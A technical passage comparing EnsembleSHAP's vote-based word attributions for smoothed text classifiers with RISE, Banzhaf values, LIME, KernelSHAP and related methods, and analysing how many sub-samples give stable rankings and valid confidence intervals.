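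Crowding out can also make a word's leave-one-out effect negative. In the text with "great", "superb" and three neutral words, the neutral words take places from the words that make a pair positive. Leaving out one neutral word raises the positive share from 0.70 to 0.83, so its effect is −0.13. A word can therefore have a negative effect even if the base model doesn't treat it as evidence against the label. More generally, a word that the base model ignores has a positive effect if the label would win more votes with one fewer informative word in each sub-sample, and a negative effect if it would win fewer.

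In longer texts the effect on each word is small, but there are many such words. Take a 100-word text with k = 20 and a rule that returns "negative" whenever "dull" is present and "positive" otherwise. The vote share for "positive" is 0.8. The Shapley value is −0.323 for "dull" and 0.0063 for each of the other 99 words, for a total of 0.62 across those 99. EnsembleSHAP gives "dull" zero and divides the 0.8 equally among the other 99 words, at 0.0081 each. All words that the base model ignores get the same score within a text, so they don't affect one another's ranking, but readers can learn little about any of them from the size of that score.

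### How much depends on the 1/C rule

The payoff of a set with fewer words than a draw takes has to be set by convention, because the smoothed classifier never labels such a text. The same problem arises when researchers use semivalues to value training data. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) describe a regression with 100 input variables, which has no well-defined solution with fewer than 100 records. The analyst has to choose a value for smaller sets, and Diehl and Wilson argue that equally defensible choices can shift credit from one record to another.

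For the smoothed classifier, changing 1/C to any other constant shifts all the Shapley values by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The word "but" gets 0.176 with a payoff of 0 and −0.024 with a payoff of 1, which is what the crude rule would return for an empty text. The choice of constant alone can therefore decide whether a neutral word appears to support the label. The ranking stays the same even if the payoff varies with the size of the set. Bubboloni and Moretti write the difference between two players' semivalues as a sum that compares only sets of equal size, so payoffs that depend only on size cancel out.

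The ranking can change if the payoff of a small set depends on which words are in it, as it would if the base model labeled the short text directly. If the model follows the crude rule on single words, the order in the five-word review stays the same. But if it labels "great" alone as negative and otherwise follows the rule, the Shapley value of "great" falls to 0.007, below the 0.076 of "acting". This mistake is plausible because one-word texts are rare in the model's training data, which consists of copies with k words. That is a good reason to prefer a constant payoff for small sets, but it also means that the agreement between EnsembleSHAP and Shapley values depends partly on how Wang and Jia define the game.

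The Shapley value depends more on that definition when the classifier keeps more of the words. In a random order of the words, a given word is among the first k with probability k/d, and in those orders its contribution relies on the definition. This happens in a fifth of the orders at the 20% keep rate of Wang and Jia's main text-classification experiments, and in three-fifths at the 60% keep rate of their main jailbreak experiments. The leave-one-out effect doesn't need the definition when k is smaller than d, because the text without one word still has at least k words to draw from.

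## How do other methods based on random masks differ?

Many explanation methods mask random parts of an input, run a model on what is left and turn the outputs into scores. They differ in how they draw the subsets, in whether they average the outputs or fit a regression to them, and in which model they query. With enough samples, the choice between averaging and regression changes the size of the scores but not their order, apart from ties. The way of drawing subsets and the choice of model can change the order as well.

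### RISE: the same average on images

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used the average behind EnsembleSHAP eight years before EnsembleSHAP did, but for image regions instead of words. It runs an image classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of a picture and defines a pixel's importance for a class as the expected score of that class when the pixel is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included. This is the same as the inclusion share A_i, except that RISE averages the model's confidence, while EnsembleSHAP counts labels. In one example, a classifier detected a cow in a photo of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

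To make a mask, RISE flips a coin for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. The enlarged masks have soft edges, so they dim some pixels instead of hiding them. RISE uses a grid instead of masking each pixel separately because small changes in pixel values can change the model's confidence a lot, and because there would be too many possible pixel masks to sample well.

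RISE computes the average by dividing each pixel's total by the expected number of times the pixel appears in the sample, not the actual number. For text, this gives the raw estimate, n_i/(kN), multiplied by d. EnsembleSHAP refines RISE by using the actual count. The larger practical difference is that Petsiuk and colleagues had to run their classifier on 4,000 or 8,000 masked images for each explanation, whereas a smoothed classifier has already classified the sub-sampled inputs to choose its label.

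### Dropping each word independently

RISE's coin flips make the number of visible cells vary from copy to copy. Text classifiers that delete each word independently, such as the one in CERT-ED, draw their copies the same way. Suppose such a classifier classifies the review "great acting but dull story" and keeps each word with probability 0.4. The base model again returns "negative" only when "dull" is present and "great" is absent, so the vote share P is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76.

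| Word | A_i | B_i | A_i − B_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| acting, but, story (each) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| dull | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.60 |

Copies without "great" are positive unless they keep "dull". They keep it 40% of the time, so B_i for "great" is 0.6. The difference is exactly zero for the three neutral words, because keeping one of them has no effect on which other words are kept. When every copy holds exactly two words, the difference for a neutral word is 0.083, because it takes a place that "dull" could have had.

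With independent dropping, A_i − B_i is the average change in the base model's output when word i joins a random set that contains each other word with probability p. In game theory, this average is called the weighted Banzhaf value, and p = ½ gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. A classifier that drops words independently can therefore compute these values for its base model from its own votes, without running the model again.

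Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia (2022), who are not the Wang and Jia who wrote *EnsembleSHAP*, developed this way of reusing samples to value training data in *Data Banzhaf*. The players are training examples, and the payoff of a set is the accuracy of a model trained on it. *Data Banzhaf* draws random subsets, trains one model on each, and computes each example's value as the mean accuracy of the models trained with it minus the mean accuracy of those trained without it. Every model therefore contributes to every example's value, whereas a simple method trains pairs of models, with and without a given example, and uses each pair for that example alone.

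*Data Banzhaf* goes too far in claiming that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue equal to such a difference of two means. The table shows that the weighted version at p = 0.4, which is also a semivalue, has the same form. The claim is correct that the Shapley value does not have this form in an arbitrary game. The smoothed classifier's Shapley values can still be computed from A_i and P, because the formula for them relies on the special structure of the voting game.

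The paper argues for the Banzhaf value mainly because it resists noise. Training the same network twice can give different accuracies, which can reorder the scores. It proves that no semivalue's ranking is more resistant to worst-case errors in the payoffs than the Banzhaf value's, which gives every subset equal weight. In a test on 20 images, repeated over five training runs, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.86 for Banzhaf values, 0.04 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leaving one example out. A text classifier usually returns the same label each time it reads the same copy, so it has no such noise, but a jailbreak defence can have it if the language model's response to the same prompt varies.

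With fixed-size draws, a classifier's Shapley values rank the words in the same order as A_i, but with independent dropping they may not. Removing a word has the same effect as setting its keep probability to zero, so the Shapley value averages the word's effect over all keep rates between 0 and p, while A_i − B_i measures it only at p. A word that matters mainly in very short copies can therefore rank higher by its Shapley value than by its inclusion share. The EnsembleSHAP paper's proof that the two orders match applies to RanMASK but not automatically to CERT-ED.

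### Fitting a regression to the votes

Another option is to fit a linear model instead of averaging. Let y be 1 when a sub-sample receives the predicted label and 0 otherwise, and let z_i be 1 when the sub-sample contains word i and 0 otherwise. Least squares finds the intercept b and coefficients β_i that minimize the squared difference between b + Σ β_i z_i and y, summed over the sub-samples. The coefficient β_i is the score for word i.

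If every sub-sample is equally likely, these coefficients rank the words in the same order as A_i. Every word then appears equally often, as does every pair of words, so swapping the coefficients of words i and j changes the squared error only through how often each word occurs together with the predicted label. For word i, that frequency is (k/d) × A_i. If A_i were larger than A_j but word i had the smaller coefficient, the swap would reduce the error, so the fit could not have been the best one.

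With fixed-size subsets, the coefficients have one degree of freedom left over. Every pair from the five-word review contains exactly two words, so adding 0.1 to all five coefficients and subtracting 0.2 from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. If we require the coefficients to sum to zero, they are

β_i = (d − 1)/(d − k) × (A_i − P),

which is 0.40 for "great", −0.60 for "dull" and 0.067 for each neutral word. With independent dropping there is no such freedom, and the coefficient is exactly A_i − B_i.

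Regression and averaging can disagree when the sample is small. An earlier example drew ten pairs of words from the review, none of which paired "great" with "dull". The inclusion shares were 1.00 for "great", 0.83 for "acting" and 0.75 for "but" and "story". A regression on the same ten votes fits every vote exactly by giving these four words the same coefficient and "dull" a coefficient lower by 1. It no longer ranks "acting" above "but" and "story", which was an error caused by the words "acting" happened to be paired with. However, it also no longer ranks "great" first, which was correct, because the sample lacks the only pair that could show that "great" outweighs "dull".

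Regression-adjusted estimators of Shapley values, which appeared in 2025, combine the two approaches. They fit a model whose Shapley values are easy to compute, then use sampling only to correct the model's errors. The same idea would work for A_i. One would fit a regression to the votes, compute the inclusion shares it predicts, and add to each word's share the average prediction error in the sub-samples that contain the word.

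### When there are fewer samples than words

Ordinary least squares needs at least as many votes as words. A 231-word review with 1,000 sub-samples meets this requirement, but with 200 sub-samples at a 20% keep rate, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the votes perfectly. The inclusion shares can still be computed, because each is an average over the roughly 40 sub-samples that contain the word, but they are noisy.

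Sparse regression, or the lasso, chooses among the possible fits by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most coefficients to zero. This works well if a few words decide the label, because the regression then has only a few effects to find. It works less well if the evidence is spread over many words, as it probably is in a news item, because the penalty removes small real effects along with the noise and leaves those words tied at zero.

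ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) uses this approach to find the parts of a document or prompt that a language model relied on for its response. It removes random parts of the context, measures how likely the model still is to give its original response, and fits a lasso to the log-odds of that probability. A single vote is either 0 or 1, and the log-odds of both are infinite, so a version for votes would have to fit the labels directly.

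With fixed-size subsets, the lasso also removes the credit that neutral words receive. If the penalty is too small to shrink the coefficients noticeably, the lasso selects, of all the equivalent fits, the one with the smallest total of absolute values. For the five-word review, that fit gives 0.33 to "great", −0.67 to "dull" and 0 to the other three words. In general, a small penalty shifts all the coefficients together until the median is zero. If most of the words in a text are neutral and equally affected by crowding out, they all end up at zero, which many users would find easier to read than EnsembleSHAP's small positive scores.

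### How LIME and KernelSHAP choose their subsets

LIME and KernelSHAP also fit regressions, but to copies of many lengths. For each copy, LIME draws the number of words to delete uniformly from 1 to d, then chooses which words. It treats repeated words as one feature, so deleting "good" deletes every "good" in the text, whereas RanMASK masks each occurrence separately.

LIME then gives more weight to longer copies. The weight of a copy that keeps m of the d words is

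exp(−(1 − √(m/d))² / (2ν²)),

where the bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls and is 0.25 by default. A copy that keeps 80% of the words has a weight of about 0.91, and a copy that keeps 20% has a weight of about 0.09. Copies of the length that a smoothed classifier reads at a 20% keep rate therefore have little influence on LIME's scores.

Dina Mardaoui and Damien Garreau worked out the values that the coefficients approach as the number of copies grows, in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. The exact formula is long, but it simplifies when the bandwidth is so large that all copies count equally. In a text with many distinct words, the coefficient of word i is then approximately

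3 × [the model's mean output when word i is present − the average of this mean over the other words].

They leave the constant unspecified, but their coefficients give about 3 for long texts. Apart from the constant, this compares a word's inclusion share with the average inclusion share, computed over copies of every length. The swapping argument applies at any bandwidth, because a copy's weight depends only on how many words are missing. LIME's limit therefore always ranks words by a weighted inclusion average.

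The bandwidth ν determines which lengths dominate that average. In one experiment, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative for ν near 0.1 and positive for ν above 0.2. In the five-word review, LIME at its default bandwidth approaches 0.65 for "great", −0.35 for "dull" and −0.04 for each neutral word. With a very large bandwidth, the values are 0.45, −0.55 and −0.05, so "dull" becomes the word with the largest effect. Mardaoui and Garreau say they know of no principled way to choose ν.

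They also show, reassuringly, that if the model checks only whether certain words are present, LIME gives those words large coefficients and the others coefficients close to zero. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) applies the same theory to a text model that uses attention, which gives each word a weight when the model combines information from the text. Under the paper's assumptions, LIME's limit is approximately a linear function of those weights plus a constant.

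KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 work on Shapley values, chooses the weights so that the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. A subset of m words, with m between 1 and d − 1, has the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d,m) × m × (d − m)].

The regression must also match the model's output exactly on the empty text and the full text. Multiplying each copy's weight by C(d,m), the number of subsets of size m, gives each size a total weight proportional to 1/[m(d − m)], which is largest for very short and nearly complete texts. In a 231-word review, copies with one word and copies with all but one together have about 17% of the total weight, while copies with 46 words have about 0.2%.

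### Which model the copies go to

LIME and KernelSHAP can explain any model, including a smoothed classifier. Applied to one with the same rule for short texts, KernelSHAP would approach the Shapley values of the voting game. However, every altered copy would need its own vote, requiring the M × N runs that EnsembleSHAP avoids. In their EnsembleSHAP comparisons, Yanting Wang and Jinyuan Jia therefore ran LIME and a Shapley method on the base model and limited each to N queries. They also ran KernelSHAP and ContextCite on the base model.

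This makes the amount of computation comparable, but it changes what is measured. A smoothed classifier that keeps 46 of 231 words uses only the base model's labels on 46-word copies. LIME and KernelSHAP measure how the base model behaves on texts of all lengths, most of which play no part in the vote. Banzhaf values have the same problem, since random subsets of the 231 words contain about 116 words on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, and practically never as few as 46. Weighted Banzhaf values with p = 0.2 come closest to matching the vote, because most of their subsets have between 40 and 52 words.

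The difference can matter when a phrase is longer than a sub-sample. Take the review "anything but dull, decent cast", and suppose the base model returns "negative" when "dull" is present, unless the copy also contains "decent" or both "anything" and "but". A smoothed classifier that keeps two words never gives the base model the whole phrase "anything but dull". In its votes, "anything" and "but" have an inclusion share of 0.75, the same as the neutral word "cast". The base model's Shapley values are 0.083 for "anything" and "but" and 0 for "cast", because the base model uses the phrase when all three of its words are present.

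Each set of scores is correct for the model it describes. The Shapley values are useful for checking whether the base model handles the phrase correctly, but they would misrepresent the vote. If the smoothed classifier kept each word independently with probability 0.4, some copies would contain the whole phrase, and A_i − B_i would be 0.096 for "anything" and "but" and still 0 for "cast".

The choice of model also determines which shortcuts are available. Methods that estimate Shapley values from random orderings add one feature at a time and record how the output changes. This is slow for images, because even a 28 × 28 image has about 10^1930 orderings and each sampled ordering takes hundreds of model runs. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) speeds this up by adding many features per step and using the network's gradients to divide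 the change among them. A gradient shows how a small change in each input would alter the output. The shortcut works for a network that returns a probability, but not for a table of votes, because each vote is a label and almost all small changes to the input leave the label the same.

### Words that act together

All these methods give one number per word, which can hide how words combine. In the version of the five-word review with independent dropping, the score of 0.40 for "great" gives no hint that the word matters only alongside "dull". Splitting the votes by both words shows this directly. The positive share is 1 with both words, 1 with only "great", 0 with only "dull" and 1 with neither. The interaction is the effect of "great" when "dull" is present minus its effect when "dull" is absent:

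(1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1.

The score of 0.40 for "great" is this interaction multiplied by the 40% chance that "dull" is present. The score for "dull" is −1, its effect without "great", plus the same 0.40.

The votes on a longer text contain similar information, but less of it about each combination of words. A 231-word review has 26,565 pairs of words and about two million triples. With 1,000 sub-samples at a 20% keep rate, a given pair appears together in about 39 sub-samples and a given triple in about 7.5. Checking every pair would produce many apparent interactions by chance.

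SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, look for interactions on the assumption that only a few are large. SPEX designs its masks so that a decoding algorithm, similar to those that correct errors in transmitted data, can identify the large interactions. It therefore needs new model runs and cannot reuse existing votes. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees, a model made of many small trees, to the outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. It could use a smoothed classifier's votes as data, although they would reveal interactions only within groups of words small enough to appear together often.

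### What each method converges to

The table gives the limits for "great acting but dull story" under the crude rule as the number of samples grows. All the methods query the base model and use its labels, except in the last row. The two sparse regression rows assume a negligible penalty.

| Method | Words kept per copy | Calculation | great | acting, but, story (each) | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
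| EnsembleSHAP | exactly 2 | average with the word, divided by d | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Least squares, coefficients summing to zero | exactly 2 | regression | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.60 |
| Sparse regression | exactly 2 | regression with a penalty | 0.33 | 0 | −0.67 |
| RISE | each with probability 0.5 | average with the word | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Banzhaf | each with probability 0.5 | average with the word minus average without it | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
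| Weighted Banzhaf | each with probability 0.4 | average with the word minus average without it | 0.40 | 0 | −0.60 |
| ContextCite, fitted to labels | each with probability 0.5 | regression with a penalty | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | 0 to 4, longer copies weighted more | regression | 0.65 | −0.04 | −0.35 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 to 5, shortest and longest weighted most | regression with fixed end points | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
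| KernelSHAP on the smoothed classifier | 0 to 5, with a full vote on each copy | regression with fixed end points | 0.26 | 0.08 | −0.29 |

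## How many samples does a precise estimate need?

A word's inclusion share, A_i, is a proportion, and the classifier estimates it from the sub-samples that happen to contain the word. There are about N(1 − ρ) of these, so the estimate is as uncertain as an opinion poll with that many respondents. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is about

√[ A_i(1 − A_i) / (N(1 − ρ)) ].

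In their main text-classification tests, Wang and Jia draw 1,000 sub-samples per text and drop 80% of the words, which gives each word about 200 appearances. They also use 200 sub-samples in some tests and 10,000 for certificates. At the same dropping rate, the standard errors are:

| Sub-samples, N | Appearances per word | Error if A_i = 0.5 | Error if A_i = 0.7 | Error if A_i = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
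| 200 | 40 | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Halving the error takes four times as many sub-samples.

The vote share P has a smaller standard error because every sub-sample counts toward it. With N = 1,000 and P = 0.7, the standard error is 0.014, so the vote is about 14 standard errors from a tie. The label is then beyond doubt, but a word with an estimated inclusion share of 0.70 could plausibly have a true share of 0.65 or 0.75. A sample large enough to choose the label can therefore be too small to rank the words.

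EnsembleSHAP's score is A_i divided by the number of words. In a 231-word review, an inclusion share of 0.70 ± 0.032 becomes a score of 0.0030 ± 0.00014. The division shrinks the error and the differences between words by the same factor, so the smaller error doesn't make the ranking more certain.

### Comparing two words

Only sub-samples that contain exactly one of two words help to rank them, because those with both words add almost the same amount to each estimate and those with neither add nothing. At a dropping rate of 80%, sub-samples with exactly one of the words make up 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the total. When N is 1,000, that is 320 sub-samples, or 160 for each word.

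If both inclusion shares are close to P, the standard error of their difference is about

√[ 2P(1 − P)ρ / (N(1 − ρ)) ],

which is 0.041 for P = 0.7 and N = 1,000. Someone who treated the two estimates as independent would get 0.046, because that calculation ignores the sub-samples they share.

Suppose the true gap between two words is 0.02. The estimates put the words in the right order about 59% of the time with 200 sub-samples, 69% with 1,000, and 94% with 10,000. The gap equals two standard errors at about 17,000 sub-samples, but a conventional significance test at the 5% level would still detect it only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 33,000 sub-samples.

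Larger gaps need far fewer sub-samples to detect, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. A gap of 0.10 reaches two standard errors with about 670 sub-samples. The default of 1,000 can therefore separate a strongly positive word from a neutral one, but it can't reliably rank two words of similar importance.

Dropping fewer words makes the estimates more precise. In Wang and Jia's main jailbreak tests, the classifier keeps 60% of the words and draws 500 sub-samples, so each word appears about 300 times. With P = 0.7, the error of a difference would be 0.024, which is slightly more than half the error in the text-classification setting, with half as many runs. However, each word then appears alongside more words in a sub-sample and has less influence on the label, so the true inclusion shares also move closer together.

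### Longer texts need more sub-samples

In a longer text, more words share the influence on the label, so A_i differs less from word to word, but its standard error does not depend on the text's length.

Let R² be the share of the variance in the votes that the best linear function of word presence explains. For the five-word review "great acting but dull story", R² is 0.76. It is below 1 because no linear function can reproduce a rule in which "dull" counts only when "great" is absent.

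The calculation compares the typical true difference between a word and the average with the typical error in estimating it:

1. A single vote, coded as 1 for the predicted label and 0 otherwise, has variance P(1 − P). The linear function explains R² × P(1 − P) of it.
2. Its coefficients are (d − 1)/(d − k) × (A_i − P), as with the least-squares fit in the previous section. Working backwards from the explained variance, the average of (A_i − P)² over the words is about R² × P(1 − P) × ρ/(1 − ρ) × 1/d.
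3. The error variance of the estimated A_i − P is about P(1 − P) × ρ/(1 − ρ) × 1/N.
4. Dividing the result of step 2 by that of step 3 leaves R² × N/d.

The root-mean-square signal-to-noise ratio over the words is therefore about

√(R² × N/d).

P and the dropping rate cancel out, although both can still affect R². Apart from R², the ratio depends only on the number of sub-samples per word of text. SST-2 sentences have about 21 words, according to Wang and Jia, and IMDB reviews average 231. A review therefore needs 11 times as many sub-samples as a sentence to reach the same ratio.

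The table assumes R² = 0.5 for both. It also gives the expected correlation between scores from two independent runs on the same text, which is the squared ratio divided by one plus the squared ratio.

| Sub-samples, N | Ratio, 21 words | Correlation between runs, 21 words | Ratio, 231 words | Correlation between runs, 231 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.2 | 0.83 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 0.96 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
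| 10,000 | 15.4 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 0.96 |

With the default 1,000 sub-samples, two runs would produce nearly the same scores for the sentence but noticeably different ones for the review. With 200, most of the variation among the review's scores would be noise.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but a simple model suggests what R² to expect. Suppose the base model adds up many small word weights and returns the predicted label whenever the total passes a threshold. If the totals follow a normal distribution, R² is 0.64 when the vote is evenly split, 0.58 at P = 0.7, 0.34 at P = 0.9 and 0.22 at P = 0.95. It falls because, in a lopsided vote, most sub-samples get the same label whether their totals barely pass the threshold or pass it easily. The word ranking can therefore be less reliable for a text whose label is more secure. For a 231-word review with P = 0.95, the ratio at N = 1,000 is only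 about 1.0, and two runs would correlate at about 0.49.

### Why a few words can still stand out

Some scores can be reliable even when the average ratio is low. Step 2 implies that the sum of (A_i − P)² over all words is about R² × P(1 − P) × ρ/(1 − ρ), whatever the length of the text. With R² = 0.5, P = 0.7 and ρ = 0.8, this sum is 0.42.

If the 231 words of a review share the total equally, each has a true inclusion share about 0.043 above or below the average. The standard error at N = 1,000 is 0.029, so few words can be distinguished from the average with confidence. But if ten words account for almost all of the total, each differs from the average by about 0.2, or seven standard errors. These ten will stand out, though the order of the other 221 is mostly due to chance.

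Among more than 200 words with no real effect, the highest estimate will typically be about 2.8 standard errors (0.08 here) above the average by chance alone. A top-ranked word that is only that far above the average may well have no real effect.

Grouping words into segments, as Wang and Jia did for long jailbreak prompts, leaves the standard error unchanged but improves the signal-to-noise ratio by reducing d. For a 372-word prompt and 200 sub-samples, ten-word segments raise N/d from 0.54 to 5.4. If R² were 0.5 in both cases, the signal-to-noise ratio would rise from 0.5 to 1.6.

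### What happened when Wang and Jia varied N

Wang and Jia report that both of their performance measures generally improve as N grows. One is the deletion test, which removes the top-ranked words and counts how often the label changes. The other measures how well the top-ranked words match those that an attacker planted or replaced. They found the same trend in their experiments on GCG, a jailbreak attack that adds a string of odd-looking text to the prompt. They attribute the gains to more precise scores, as the formulas predict.

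Using more sub-samples can make little difference when a test doesn't need precise estimates. Going from 200 to 1,000 sub-samples more than halves the standard error, but in the deletion test on texts altered by TextFooler, it raised the rate of label changes with normalised scores by only 0.01 on each dataset. If each rate comes from 200 texts, that is a difference of about two texts, which could easily be chance.

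This is consistent with the calculation for long texts. TextFooler replaced about 14 words in the average IMDB review, while the test deletes 46 words from a review of 231. The replaced words can be in almost any order within the top 46, and a few can rank below it, without affecting the result. A user who reads only the top five words needs a more precise ranking than this test does.

Certified detection is a proven lower bound on how many of an attacker's changed words appear in the explanation. Wang and Jia found that raising N improved it significantly. The bound is based on the worst value that the sample allows for each word, so reducing uncertainty directly improves the bound.

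### Intervals that hold for every word

Wang and Jia compute those worst values with Clopper-Pearson intervals. Suppose a word appears in N_i sub-samples, and n_i of them receive the label. The lower limit is the true share at which the chance of n_i or more votes is exactly δ, the error that the user allows. The upper limit is the share at which the chance of n_i or fewer votes is also δ.

Clopper-Pearson intervals remain valid when the standard-error formula fails. If all 40 sub-samples containing a word receive the label, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true share were known to be 1. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.91 to 1.

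A certificate needs the limits to hold for every word at once. If each limit had a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 231 words would have two or three wrong limits on average. Wang and Jia therefore divide the total allowed chance of error, β, equally among the d words, so each limit has at most a β/d chance of being wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one limit fails is no more than the sum of these chances, which is β.

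Dividing the error makes the intervals wider. For a word with 140 votes from 200 appearances and β = 0.01, the limits are about 0.62 and 0.77 if the user considers only that word. They become 0.58 and 0.80 in a 21-word text, and 0.56 and 0.81 in a 231-word text. With N = 10,000 and the same proportion of votes, the interval in the 231-word text narrows to about 0.66 to 0.74.

Wang and Jia examine this penalty in a simulation where all words have the same true share, so their estimates differ only by chance. At a fixed keep rate, shorter texts had higher certified detection rates. Wang and Jia attribute this to the union bound and note that a larger N compensates. The penalty grows slowly. Going from 21 words to 231 widens the intervals by roughly a fifth, while the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of 3.3. This slow growth also helps explain why they found that β hardly affects certified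 detection. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.001 widens the intervals for a 231-word text by only about 13%.

The printed formulas contain two slips. The standard limits are quantiles of the Beta distribution:

- lower limit: the δ quantile of Beta(n_i, N_i − n_i + 1)
- upper limit: the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(n_i + 1, N_i − n_i)

In their appendix, Wang and Jia use Beta(n_i, N_i − n_i + 1) for both limits of the interval. Their upper limit is therefore the one the standard formula gives for a word with one vote fewer. It is usually too low by about 1/N_i, or 0.0005 for a word with 2,000 appearances, which is small compared with the width of the interval.

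The printed formula is wrong at the extremes. It is undefined when a label gets no votes, because a Beta distribution can't have a parameter of zero. When the vote is unanimous, it gives a limit just below 1, although the true share may be exactly 1. Words with no votes for a losing label must be common in confidently classified texts, so the experiments probably used the standard form. The formulas for the limits on the vote shares contain the same error.

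The other slip is in the error budget. Each of the d words has a lower and an upper limit, and each limit may fail with probability β/d, so the probability that at least one fails may be as high as 2β. For a single label, β = 0.01 therefore guarantees 98% confidence in the word limits, not 99%. Allowing β/(2d) per limit would correct this and widen the intervals by about 4% in a 231-word text.

### Testing whether the ranking is settled

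These intervals are wider than needed for deciding which of two words ranks higher, because they must hold for all words at once and they ignore the sub-samples that the two words share. In a 231-word text with N = 1,000, the intervals for two words overlap unless their estimates differ by at least about 0.25, but a difference of 0.10 is already more than two standard errors of the difference.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) study a version of LIME that selects features one at a time, each time choosing the one that correlates best with what the earlier choices leave unexplained. Their method, *S-LIME*, compares the two leading candidates and estimates the chance that a new sample of the same size would put them in the same order. If the chance is too low, it calculates a larger sample size and starts again.

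The same test would work for inclusion shares. For 95% confidence that a second run will rank two words in the same order, the estimated gap between their shares must exceed 1.645 × √2 × the standard error of the difference. The √2 accounts for the second run's own error. With P = 0.7 and N = 1,000, the gap must exceed 0.095. If the observed gap is 0.05, the S-LIME formula gives a total of about 3,600 sub-samples. The extra 2,600 each require a new run of the base model, so a stable ranking can require more model runs than the original vote, although the new votes also make the vote share more precise.

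A ranking from 1,000 samples can be unstable. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 20 times on the same input at this sample size and measured the overlap between each pair of top-five lists, dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either list. Two lists that share only two of their five features have an overlap of 0.25. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, the average overlap was 0.59. For a network that predicts sepsis from 600 features (24 hourly readings of 25 measurements), it was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another.

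S-LIME raised the overlap to 0.85 on the cancer data, using at most 10,000 samples. For the two sepsis patients, it reached 1.0 and 0.78, using at most 100,000. The two experiments differ in their models and data as well as in the number of features, but the pattern fits the scaling with N/d.

S-LIME repeats its test after each enlargement of the sample. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) point out that repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds produces too many false positives, because each repetition is another chance to get one. They offer a sequential test that remains valid whenever the user stops, and a method that discards the data for any two features it can't separate and samples both again. The sequential test suits a voting classifier better, because every sub-sample contributes to the scores of many words, so discarding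 the data for two of them would affect the rest.

Given an existing sample, Goldwasser and Hooker test how many of the top ranks are reliable. They compare the leading feature with all the others, then the next feature with all those below it, and stop at the first rank that fails. Their p-values account for the leader having been chosen for its high score, so they don't need to divide the allowed error among all possible pairs. A variant checks only whether the top K features are the right ones, in any order. This is often all a user needs, and close scores within the top K don't affect it.

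When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the test reduces to a familiar comparison of two means. The number of observations needed for each feature is then

(z / gap)² × (σ_i² + σ_j²),

where z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate and σ_i² is the variance of a single observation. For two words with inclusion shares near 0.7 and a gap of 0.05, this gives 645 appearances per word, or about 3,200 sub-samples at a 20% keep rate. The formula assumes that the two estimates are independent. Allowing for the sub-samples they share reduces the requirement to about 2,600. Goldwasser and Hooker likewise found that their tests stayed valid, and were somewhat cautious, on scores with mild correlation.

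In a test of Shapley estimates on a credit dataset with 20 features, even the top-ranked feature could not be verified at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs. That figure is for tabular data and doesn't carry over to text, but a 231-word review has far more candidates for the top rank.

More sub-samples can't remove instability that comes from training. If a developer retrains the base model on slightly different data, the true inclusion shares change too. *RoSHAP*, by Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), addresses this problem by refitting the model on many random resamples of the training data and recomputing the scores each time. Each feature then gets the score

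(1 − P₀) × m²/s,

where P₀ is the share of refits in which its importance was zero, m is the median of its nonzero importances and s is the standard deviation over the refits. A feature ranks highly if its importance is frequent, large and stable.

In a simulation with ten informative features among 1,000, a single run of SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based methods, ranked four of the ten in the top 12. RoSHAP ranked eight there, with either 1,000 refits or ten. Refitting a language model ten times still takes a lot of compute. Resampling the existing votes needs no new runs, but it measures only the error from drawing sub-samples. The formula would also need care, because s would shrink as N grew, raising every score without any word becoming more important.

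### Getting more precision from each run

For very short texts, the classifier can avoid sampling error by using every possible sub-sample. A 21-word sentence with four words kept has only 5,985 of them. Running the base model on all of them gives the exact scores and takes fewer runs than the 10,000 random draws that Wang and Jia use for a certificate. This quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer, since a 30-word sentence with six words kept has almost 600,000 sub-samples.

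Regression can give more precise estimates from the same votes, because it corrects for which other words happened to appear alongside each word. With R² = 0.5 and 1,000 sub-samples of a 231-word review, the error variance of the regression estimates is about 65% of that of the inclusion shares, which is equivalent to having about 50% more sub-samples. However, fitting 231 coefficients also adds noise. With fewer than roughly d/R² sub-samples, where d is the number of words (462 sub-samples here), the regression estimates are less precise than the inclusion shares.

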